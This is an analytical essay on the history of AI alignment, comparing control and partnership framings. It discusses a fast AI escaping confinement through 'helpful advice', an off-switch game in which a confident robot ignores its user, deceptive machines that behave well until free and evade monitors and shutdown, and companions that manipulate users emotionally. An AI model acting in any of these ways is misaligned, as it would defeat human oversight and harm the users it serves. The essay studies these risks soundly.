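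If a person and a machine do equal amounts of work this year, and the machine's output doubles every year while the person's stays the same, the person's share falls to about 0.1 percent after ten years. But someone who does little of the work can still decide its purpose, as Ashby did when he chose a plumber and his secretary looked up the number. He could also check the number by calling it. The person's shrinking share becomes more worrying when she can no longer check the result, because she may not know whether the machine pursued her goal or another one.

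Vinge argued that people could not safely confine machines that think much faster than they do. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would give them "helpful advice" that also set him free. Vinge was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely.

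The masters could study any advice for a month before acting on it, and the prisoner's speed would then matter much less. Vinge's other example is harder to answer. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. If machines ever surpass people as people surpass dogs, more time won't help human reviewers understand the advice.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A writer at Econlib (2016) objected to how Yudkowsky used a similar premise. He argued that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry about AIs, since people aren't automatically nice either, and that the premise should be that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but mainly because governments would build such machines on purpose, and he considered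 this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, a highly intelligent machine could have harmful ones, though this doesn't show that it probably will. Such a machine could be more dangerous than an equally malicious government, because no existing government can copy its best strategist a million times. The premise is also compatible with relational alignment, since something other than intelligence must then determine a machine's goals, and years of working with people might be part of it. It also applies to people with amplified intelligence, as Vinge recognized when he worried about the traits evolution had given them.

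Vinge overstated the force of competition when he claimed that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. He argued that a law against superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, although such tests could have military value. Software experiments are easier to hide than nuclear explosions, so the comparison shows only that competition does not always prevent restraint.

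Competition is also a problem for control. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so people would develop the more dangerous versions. A firm that drops its human reviewers to save time has the same reason to drop a safety rule. If competition has this effect, people have a reason to want laws or agreements between companies, whichever approach they prefer.

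**Irreversibility.** Yudkowsky observed that extinction is stable, since a dead planet stays dead. A species that faces the same extinction risk every year has an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk is about 1 in 1.4 million. He thought people would need greater intelligence to reduce the risks that far, and that the alternatives were probably "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

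Unlike extinction, most mistakes by AI systems can be undone. A supporter of partnership could therefore reserve strict control for irreversible actions, but would have to recognize those actions beforehand.

These objections still leave a narrower case for control. A capable machine might have harmful goals, people might not understand its advice, and some mistakes would be permanent. These are good reasons to want a way of correcting the machine that doesn't depend on its goodwill. But they don't justify giving up on partnership, which is central to two of the best-known proposals from researchers worried about AI risk.

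### A game in which only the person knows the goal

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what she does. The cooperative version treats this as a game between a person and a robot. Both act and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises them as it observes her actions. Learning what she values helps the robot earn a higher reward.

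In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of Harriet, who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Her robot, Robbie, sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Before seeing her choice, Robbie considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so Harriet slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But Robbie would take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She therefore does better by giving up a little value to teach Robbie what she wants. When both play this way, she makes two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55.

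This is real cooperation, because Harriet chooses her action with Robbie's interpretation in mind and Robbie interprets it as a message. It is much closer to Pask's conversations than to programming a machine with a fixed goal. But only Robbie is uncertain about the goal, θ. Harriet knows it from the start, and it doesn't change. So the game leaves out the town clerk's difficulty in working out what she meant by "fair", and Licklider's aim of having a computer help formulate a problem.

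### When a machine should let itself be switched off

The same group used this idea in 2017 to study why a machine might let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the user to decide. A user who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot lets the user stop it because the user has information it lacks.

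If the user makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40 percent this is 2, the same as acting immediately. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring her.

The robot's confidence matters as well. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, waiting pays only while e is below 1 − p:

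| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a user who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The robot's reason to defer therefore weakens as it gets better at judging what people want. As in Licklider's interim, the person keeps her say only while she adds something. A robot with good judgment might be right to go ahead. But a robot that is 99 percent sure when it should be only 60 percent sure will also ignore a user who errs 5 percent of the time, even though acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5.5.

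Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to wait. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that is 99 percent sure has an expected value of −0.1 if it acts and about 8.9 if it waits for the user, who errs 5 percent of the time. It should wait even though she makes mistakes more often than it does. This holds only if the robot knows how bad the outcome could be, so the off-switch depends on the robot having learned at least that much about what people value.

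### Iterated amplification

The researcher Paul Christiano tried to keep people's judgment useful on problems too hard for them to judge alone. In his method, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. She divides the question into easier ones, gives one to each copy, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, she works with copies of the new assistant and can take on harder questions.

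For example, a city official might be deciding whether to build a tram line. She could ask one copy of the assistant about construction costs, another about likely passengers and a third about the effects on traffic. In later rounds, each assistant could answer its part as well as a person helped by a team of earlier assistants.

If every question breaks into five smaller ones, then after four rounds one answer from the assistant replaces the answers to 5⁴, or 625, of the simplest questions. This resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, except that the assistant improves each round while the person stays much the same. Christiano also hoped the resulting assistant would keep the person's intentions, because every step began with human judgment.

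Errors can accumulate just as quickly. If each of the 625 simple answers has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is about 0.2 percent. A person who notices contradictions can catch some errors, but no single person sees the whole chain. Some problems may also be hard to divide. A mathematician, for example, may need to hold an entire proof in mind to see what is wrong with it. In 2018 Christiano and two colleagues tested the method on simple algorithmic problems, using a program instead of a person to divide the questions. It worked on those problems, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence that it would work on questions like the one about trams.

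### Separate funding and readerships

Some historians suggest that later writers on AI risk may have neglected partnership because they had not read the earlier work on it, since AI, cybernetics and human-computer interaction had become separate fields. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who says that supporters of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, gained control of national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded" cybernetics. In his account, this wiped out research on self-organizing systems, neural networks and adaptive machines.

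If Cariani is right, the loss of funding would help explain why machines like Pask's had few successors. But Rodemann and Bailie quote Cariani in a short background note in a mathematical paper that is careless with the history. They date the Macy conferences on cybernetics from 1941 to 1960, but in the passage they quote, the conferences end in 1953. They also mention that Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded much of modern learning theory, were students of a leading cybernetician, so the separation was not complete.

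Funding explains the neglect of Licklider and Engelbart less well, because in the 1960s Licklider's office at ARPA paid for both Engelbart's work and major AI laboratories.

There is better evidence for separate readerships. When Hanson suggested Engelbart as someone who might have taken over the world with self-improving tools, Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He understood the suggestion only after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 report, and by then he had been writing about AI safety for at least seven years. He still found Engelbart's program inadequate, and he gave reasons. The division between fields may explain why he came to Engelbart so late, but it can't explain that judgment. Vinge knew the idea of symbiosis well and still doubted that it would be safe.

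### Calls for biological enhancement

Some writers on AI risk have since returned to improving people, now mainly through biology. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification is likely to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. It partly defers to Yudkowsky, who now suggests amplification as perhaps the main way out if people can delay very capable AI for a time. Faggella interviewed him on the subject in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Yudkowsky once expected building AI from scratch to be easier than enhancing humans. He now places his hope in enhancement, apparently because he has become more pessimistic about AI alignment, not because biology has become easy.

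*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* objects that genetic methods are too slow, and that a person with an IQ of 200 might still be unable to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. The second objection takes IQ too literally. It also assumes that enhanced people would have to outwit an AI that already exists, when they might instead work out how to build a safe one or recognize that nobody should build such an AI yet.

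The objection about time is stronger. A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 would not be a 25-year-old researcher until the early 2050s. Electronic implants might be quicker, but the same post points out that technology good enough to link a brain to useful artificial intelligence could also help someone build a superintelligence without the brain. The post calls brain emulation the most promising route, provided its developers refrain from building superintelligence when they could.

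Biological enhancement therefore needs a long delay in AI development, which somebody would have to enforce despite the competition Vinge described. Enhancement could also create the kind of elite he worried about. If only some families can afford it, other people may have to trust the judgment of a small group whose reasoning they can't follow, much as they would with a machine.

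## What relational accounts of alignment take from the early work

Biological enhancement would change people so they could keep up with machines. Relational accounts of alignment also expect people to change, but by working with AI. Only some of these accounts cite the early writers, and those that do may credit an early text with something it doesn't contain.

### Bidirectional alignment

Shen and colleagues built their framework on a review that narrowed 34,213 publications to 411. In the framework, people and AI both adapt. The AI may be an assistant that people steer or a partner to which they delegate tasks, but people set the goals in both cases. Because people disagree, Shen and colleagues suggest combining their values using methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

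Of the 2024 review's 243 references, one is to Wiener's 1960 article and none is to Licklider, Engelbart or Pask. When Shen and colleagues call alignment an ongoing, mutual problem, they cite Wikipedia's article on AI alignment. They also describe AI assistants as having a "symbiotic relationship" with users, but give no source for the phrase. Apparently, many people now use the word without having read Licklider.

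Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, kept the framework and asked the research community to say explicitly what it means by alignment. They describe the human half as support for "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation to rapidly advancing AI". In this wording, the advance of AI is a given and people adapt to it, whereas Engelbart wanted people to direct the changes on both sides. The framework does allow people to resist, since the 2024 version counts regulation among the ways a society can respond to AI.

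In the 2024 review, Shen and colleagues suggest forecasting how people's values may develop so that AI can adapt in advance. This could weaken people's control over their own values. If an email assistant predicts that a woman will lose interest in her sister's letters and starts cutting each one to a single line, she will read less of them, and the forecast may come true because the assistant acted on it. A safer assistant would use the forecast only as a reason to ask her what she wants.

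### Intelligence in the interaction

Licklider's influence is easier to document in the work of Nicholas Davis, who builds programs that draw with people. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) argues that researchers should make the interaction between a person and an AI system their main subject, because intelligence and meaning emerge there and not only inside either partner.

AI Drawing Partner, a program that draws with a user, measures their interaction as it happens. In one 108-second session, the user drew for 15.5 seconds and waited for the rest. She drew ten lines and the program drew twenty. The software counted one new idea from her and two from itself, and classified both partners as "followers". Counts like these can show that one partner is taking over, but not who chose the drawing's subject.

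Davis takes symbiosis in Licklider's 1960 paper to be about how computers enhance human abilities, and says his own theory is about what emerges between the partners. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because Licklider already expected that an analyst would sometimes struggle to separate the person's contribution from the computer's.

Davis does not cite Engelbart, Wiener or Pask, but second-order cybernetics may have reached him indirectly. He relies on enaction, the theory that living things make sense of the world by acting in it, and cites *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Francisco Varela co-wrote. Varela had written the introduction to a 1981 collection of von Foerster's papers. Davis also cites Ezequiel Di Paolo on how people make sense of things together, and Di Paolo co-wrote the account of Pask's "maverick machines". These connections make an influence plausible, but they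 do not show that Davis got any particular idea this way.

In Davis's theory, the AI is a participant that takes turns and introduces ideas. Goals may shift or diverge during the work, but Davis wants the people affected to help shape them and users to be able to contest and reverse what the AI does. He divided the work on his own paper similarly, using ChatGPT to help him brainstorm, organize the literature and revise, while taking sole responsibility for the ideas and conclusions.

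Most of this is still theory. Davis proposes six hypotheses but reports no results for them. One is that people will rate a collaboration more highly when both partners contribute about equally.

Tong cites both Licklider and Engelbart, and calls systems in which person and AI adapt to each other the modern realization of Licklider's call for closer coupling. But Licklider expected only modest adjustments, and mutual adaptation is much closer to the ideas of Engelbart and Pask. Tong also concludes that AI works best as an internal component of a person's thinking, which sounds more like Engelbart's H-LAM/T system than like a colleague.

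### Attachment and a symbiotic society

In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk and four colleagues proposed "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how an AI system behaves within the relationship it and its user create together. The user's preferences may change during that relationship, so the system can satisfy her partly by changing what she wants. A system trained to please people may learn to sound hurt when a user says goodbye, because this keeps her talking. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of behavior social reward hacking.

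Kirk and colleagues let users set the goals but ask which of those goals should count. Suppose a user talks to an AI companion every evening and enjoys each conversation. After six months, she has stopped meeting her friends without ever deciding to. A designer who rated each conversation separately would find nothing wrong.

Yi Zeng and colleagues, also in 2025, were more concerned with AI that surpasses people. Researchers call aligning such systems superalignment, and Zeng's group redefined it as "co-alignment" between people and AI in a sustainable symbiotic society. They want AI to develop self-awareness, empathy and the ability to infer people's intentions unprompted, which is far more agency than Licklider gave his computer, though people would still make the final decisions.

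Zeng's group and Licklider both write about symbiosis, but the shared word is weak evidence of influence, and the two use it differently. Licklider expected symbiosis to end once machines surpassed their human partners, while a "sustainable" symbiotic society would have to continue after that point.

### Two attempts to make it work

*Co-Alignment* (2025) compares mutual adaptation with one-way alignment in a navigation task. Pairs succeeded 85.5 percent of the time when both partners adapted and 70.3 percent under one-way alignment. Mutual adaptation also made the pairs 23 percent more robust in unfamiliar conditions, which the paper counts as an improvement in safety.

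The "human" partners in this experiment were simulated, so they could adapt without becoming tired, attached to the AI or less skilled. The result shows that two programs can benefit from adjusting to each other, but people might adjust differently. Robustness in unfamiliar conditions is also only one part of safety, and it doesn't show whether an AI would misuse its influence over its partner.

*Co-Alignment* limits adaptation with a budget based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If a person's choices had probabilities q before and p afterwards, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the choices.

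Suppose she used to pick each of two routes half the time, and now picks the left one 80 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A budget of 0.1 would rule out this change. It would also rule out an equal shift to the right-hand route, because the divergence measures only the size of the change, not whether it was good for her.

The starting point matters too. If the designer resets it every month, she can move from 50 to 60 percent, then to 70, then to 80, though each step measures no more than 0.03. A budget measured from her original behavior would catch this gradual change but also block improvements she would welcome. *Co-Alignment* acknowledges that a technical limit can't settle how much influence an AI should have over how people think.

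*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* describes something closer to Pask's tested agreement. A person and an AI work out a shared set of signs for what they both observe. One proposes a sign, and the other accepts or rejects it using the Metropolis-Hastings rule. A partner always accepts a sign that fits its own observations at least as well as its current one. If the new sign fits half as well, the partner accepts it half the time. The signs they agree on therefore reflect both partners' evidence.

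However, neither partner has to explain a sign. They might agree to call an object a "lamp" even though one means anything that gives light and the other means anything with a shade. Teachback would probably expose the difference. The paper also mentions studies in which users refine their own definition of a concept while teaching it to a model, much as the town clerk did with "fair".

### Which ideas have descended

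These are the main early ideas and their present forms:

| Early idea | Present form | Evidence of influence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the machine's purpose right (Wiener) | The half of bidirectional alignment that fits AI to people | Direct: Shen and colleagues quote Wiener | The purpose now covers many people's values, which may conflict |
| Mutual adaptation (Pask, Engelbart) | Bidirectional alignment and co-adaptation | Weak: Shen and colleagues cite neither, and Tong credits Licklider | AI can learn about its user, and her values may change as well as her methods |
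| Joint formulation of problems (Licklider) | AI that helps people work out what they want | Mixed: Davis and Tong cite Licklider, but Shen and colleagues don't | The question has widened from stating a problem to stating one's values |
| Tested agreement (Pask) | Signs that both partners must accept | Resemblance: neither Shen and colleagues nor Davis cites Pask | Partners can agree without explaining or deriving anything |
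| Developing tools and methods together (Engelbart) | Human adaptation to AI, including AI literacy | Limited: Tong cites Engelbart, but Shen and colleagues and Davis don't | Companies usually change the tool, and users adjust to it |
| Directability (Klein and colleagues) | Ways to halt, redirect or reverse an AI's actions | Indirect at most: Davis cites Shneiderman on human control | Software increasingly watches the AI on people's behalf |

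Wiener's warning is the only early idea that can be traced directly to Shen and colleagues' review. The ideas that make their framework relational most resemble those of Pask and Engelbart, whom they don't cite. This is some evidence that researchers reached similar conclusions independently, although ideas can also spread through textbooks, teachers and products without being cited.

### Concerns the early writers did not have

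In Licklider's example of symbiosis, the fig tree and the wasp both benefit, but he never said what the computer would get from its partnership with people. He had no reason to in 1960, but some researchers now think that AI systems might come to have interests. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters.

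Most relational authors still write only about human interests. The values in Shen and colleagues' framework are human values, and Davis discusses human flourishing and credit for human work. Zeng's proposal raises the question of AI's own interests more directly, because an AI with a sense of self might have some. If it did, people might be obliged to limit what they ask of it. Such obligations could conflict with safety, since it would be harder to justify switching off a machine that had a claim to continue running. Wiener compared machines to slaves, but he was asking whether people could control them rather than what people might owe them.

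Emotional dependence is also a new concern in this line of work, though it had come up elsewhere in computing. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s by turning users' statements into questions. He later described how his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Licklider and Engelbart wrote about people working on intellectual problems and did not consider that someone might prefer the computer's company to other people's.

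Emotional dependence on a machine matters for safety because several protections rely on the user's willingness to correct or stop it. Someone who depends on an AI companion may not want to press the stop button, even if it works. The musicians who thought of Musicolour as an extension of themselves could leave it when the show ended, but a companion's user may not have that separation.

### What has dropped out

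These accounts leave out Licklider's time limit on the partnership. Shen and colleagues describe an ongoing process, Davis writes about sustained participation, and Zeng's group wants a society that lasts. None builds its framework around a date or a level of ability at which the partnership would end.

There is a reasonable case for leaving it out. If people take part in alignment because the values are theirs, and not because they improve the results, they still have a role when they can no longer contribute technically. But that leaves open how they will keep the role once nobody needs their help. Shen and colleagues found that most studies of collaboration assumed an AI less capable than its user, and they list work with equally or more capable AI as a neglected subject. The research behind their framework therefore comes mainly from the conditions in which partnership is easiest.

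Engelbart's demand for training has faded but not disappeared. Shen and colleagues report that researchers have often tried to explain an AI's individual decisions but seldom taught people the general skills to use and criticize it. They cite an earlier experiment by Shen and Huang, in which explanations that AI researchers considered effective did not help ordinary people identify a system's errors.

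Shen and colleagues want to fill this gap with education and simulated exercises in which people practice spotting risky AI behavior. Bainbridge suggested simulators for plant operators for similar reasons. Engelbart's program was a larger undertaking, in which trained users would also redesign their tools and ways of working. Companies have little reason to ask users for that much effort when a rival sells an assistant that anyone can use right away.

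### When one partner is much stronger

A relationship protects people only if they can act against a partner who treats them badly. People can usually rely on a colleague partly because they can complain, refuse to help or leave. Critics of relational alignment can object that these protections fail against a partner that is far stronger or deceptive.

Game theory shows how a long relationship can keep even a selfish machine cooperating. Suppose a machine gets 3 points from each round in which it cooperates with a person. It can cheat to get 5 points in one round, but the person then stops cooperating and the machine gets only 1 point in every later round. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues after each round, the machine's expected total is 3/(1 − δ) points from cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from cheating. Cooperating earns at least as many points as cheating whenever δ is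 0.5 or more.

Now suppose the machine is so strong that she can't withdraw. It gets 5 points every time it cheats, and no value of δ makes cooperation the better choice for it, so the length of the relationship no longer protects her.

The machine might treat her well anyway because it has good goals. Her safety would then depend on those goals, which is the problem the control framing started from. Even if the machine had developed those goals through years of working with people, people would still need some way to check that it had them.

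A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence of a machine's honesty than it seems. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a machine is deceptive and is behaving well only until it can act freely. If a deceptive machine never slips, a clean record over the first thousand tasks leaves that chance at 10 percent, because an honest machine would have the same record. If a deceptive machine slips and gets caught once in a thousand tasks on average, the clean record lowers the chance to about 4 percent. People can learn about a machine's honesty from their relationship with it only to the extent that deceptive machines make mistakes people can notice.

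Shen and colleagues accept that advanced AI may mislead people or seek power, and that developers may not notice this during training. In a part of their framework called "Safeguarding Co-adaptation", they propose modular systems that people can understand, override procedures that let operators halt or redirect an AI, and monitors that learn its normal behavior and flag departures from it. These measures are sensible, but most come from the control framing. A monitor that learns an AI's normal behavior may also come to treat slow changes in that behavior as normal.

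They also suggest comparing an AI's behavior with the activity inside its neural network, as a polygraph compares a person's answers with physical signs. Looking inside the system is a promising response to deception because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses to report. The polygraph comparison is less reassuring, since the American Psychological Association, on the page they cite, is skeptical that polygraphs can detect lies.

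Davis's reply is to monitor the relationship itself for what he calls interactional drift, a gradual change in its quality. For example, one partner may start to dominate, or the partners' goals may slowly diverge. He predicts that tracking drift will reveal trouble earlier than checking the final results would. That could work well for a drawing program that has become repetitive, but it is a poor defense against deception. A manipulative partner has a strong reason to keep the collaboration smooth, balanced and responsive, and its flattery might even improve the scores.

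Zeng's group combines outside oversight with empathy. This addresses the problem of a machine stronger than people better than a promise of continued cooperation does, since a machine that cared about people would have a reason to treat them well even if it didn't need their help. But a deceptive machine could imitate empathy, and the people with the final say would need a way to enforce their decisions. Kirk and colleagues address a subtler imbalance, in which the machine never disobeys but the user gradually loses the ability or the wish to disagree with it. Their account gives designers a reason to check how the user is doing over months, though it was not meant to stop a superintelligence.

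Control also has trouble with a machine that is much stronger than people and deceives them successfully, because such a machine could pass its tests, hide its goals and avoid being switched off. The objection therefore doesn't show that control would succeed where relationships fail. It does give people a reason to build both kinds of protection while they can still refuse, inspect and stop the machine, and to avoid treating a pleasant working relationship as proof that they will always be able to do so.
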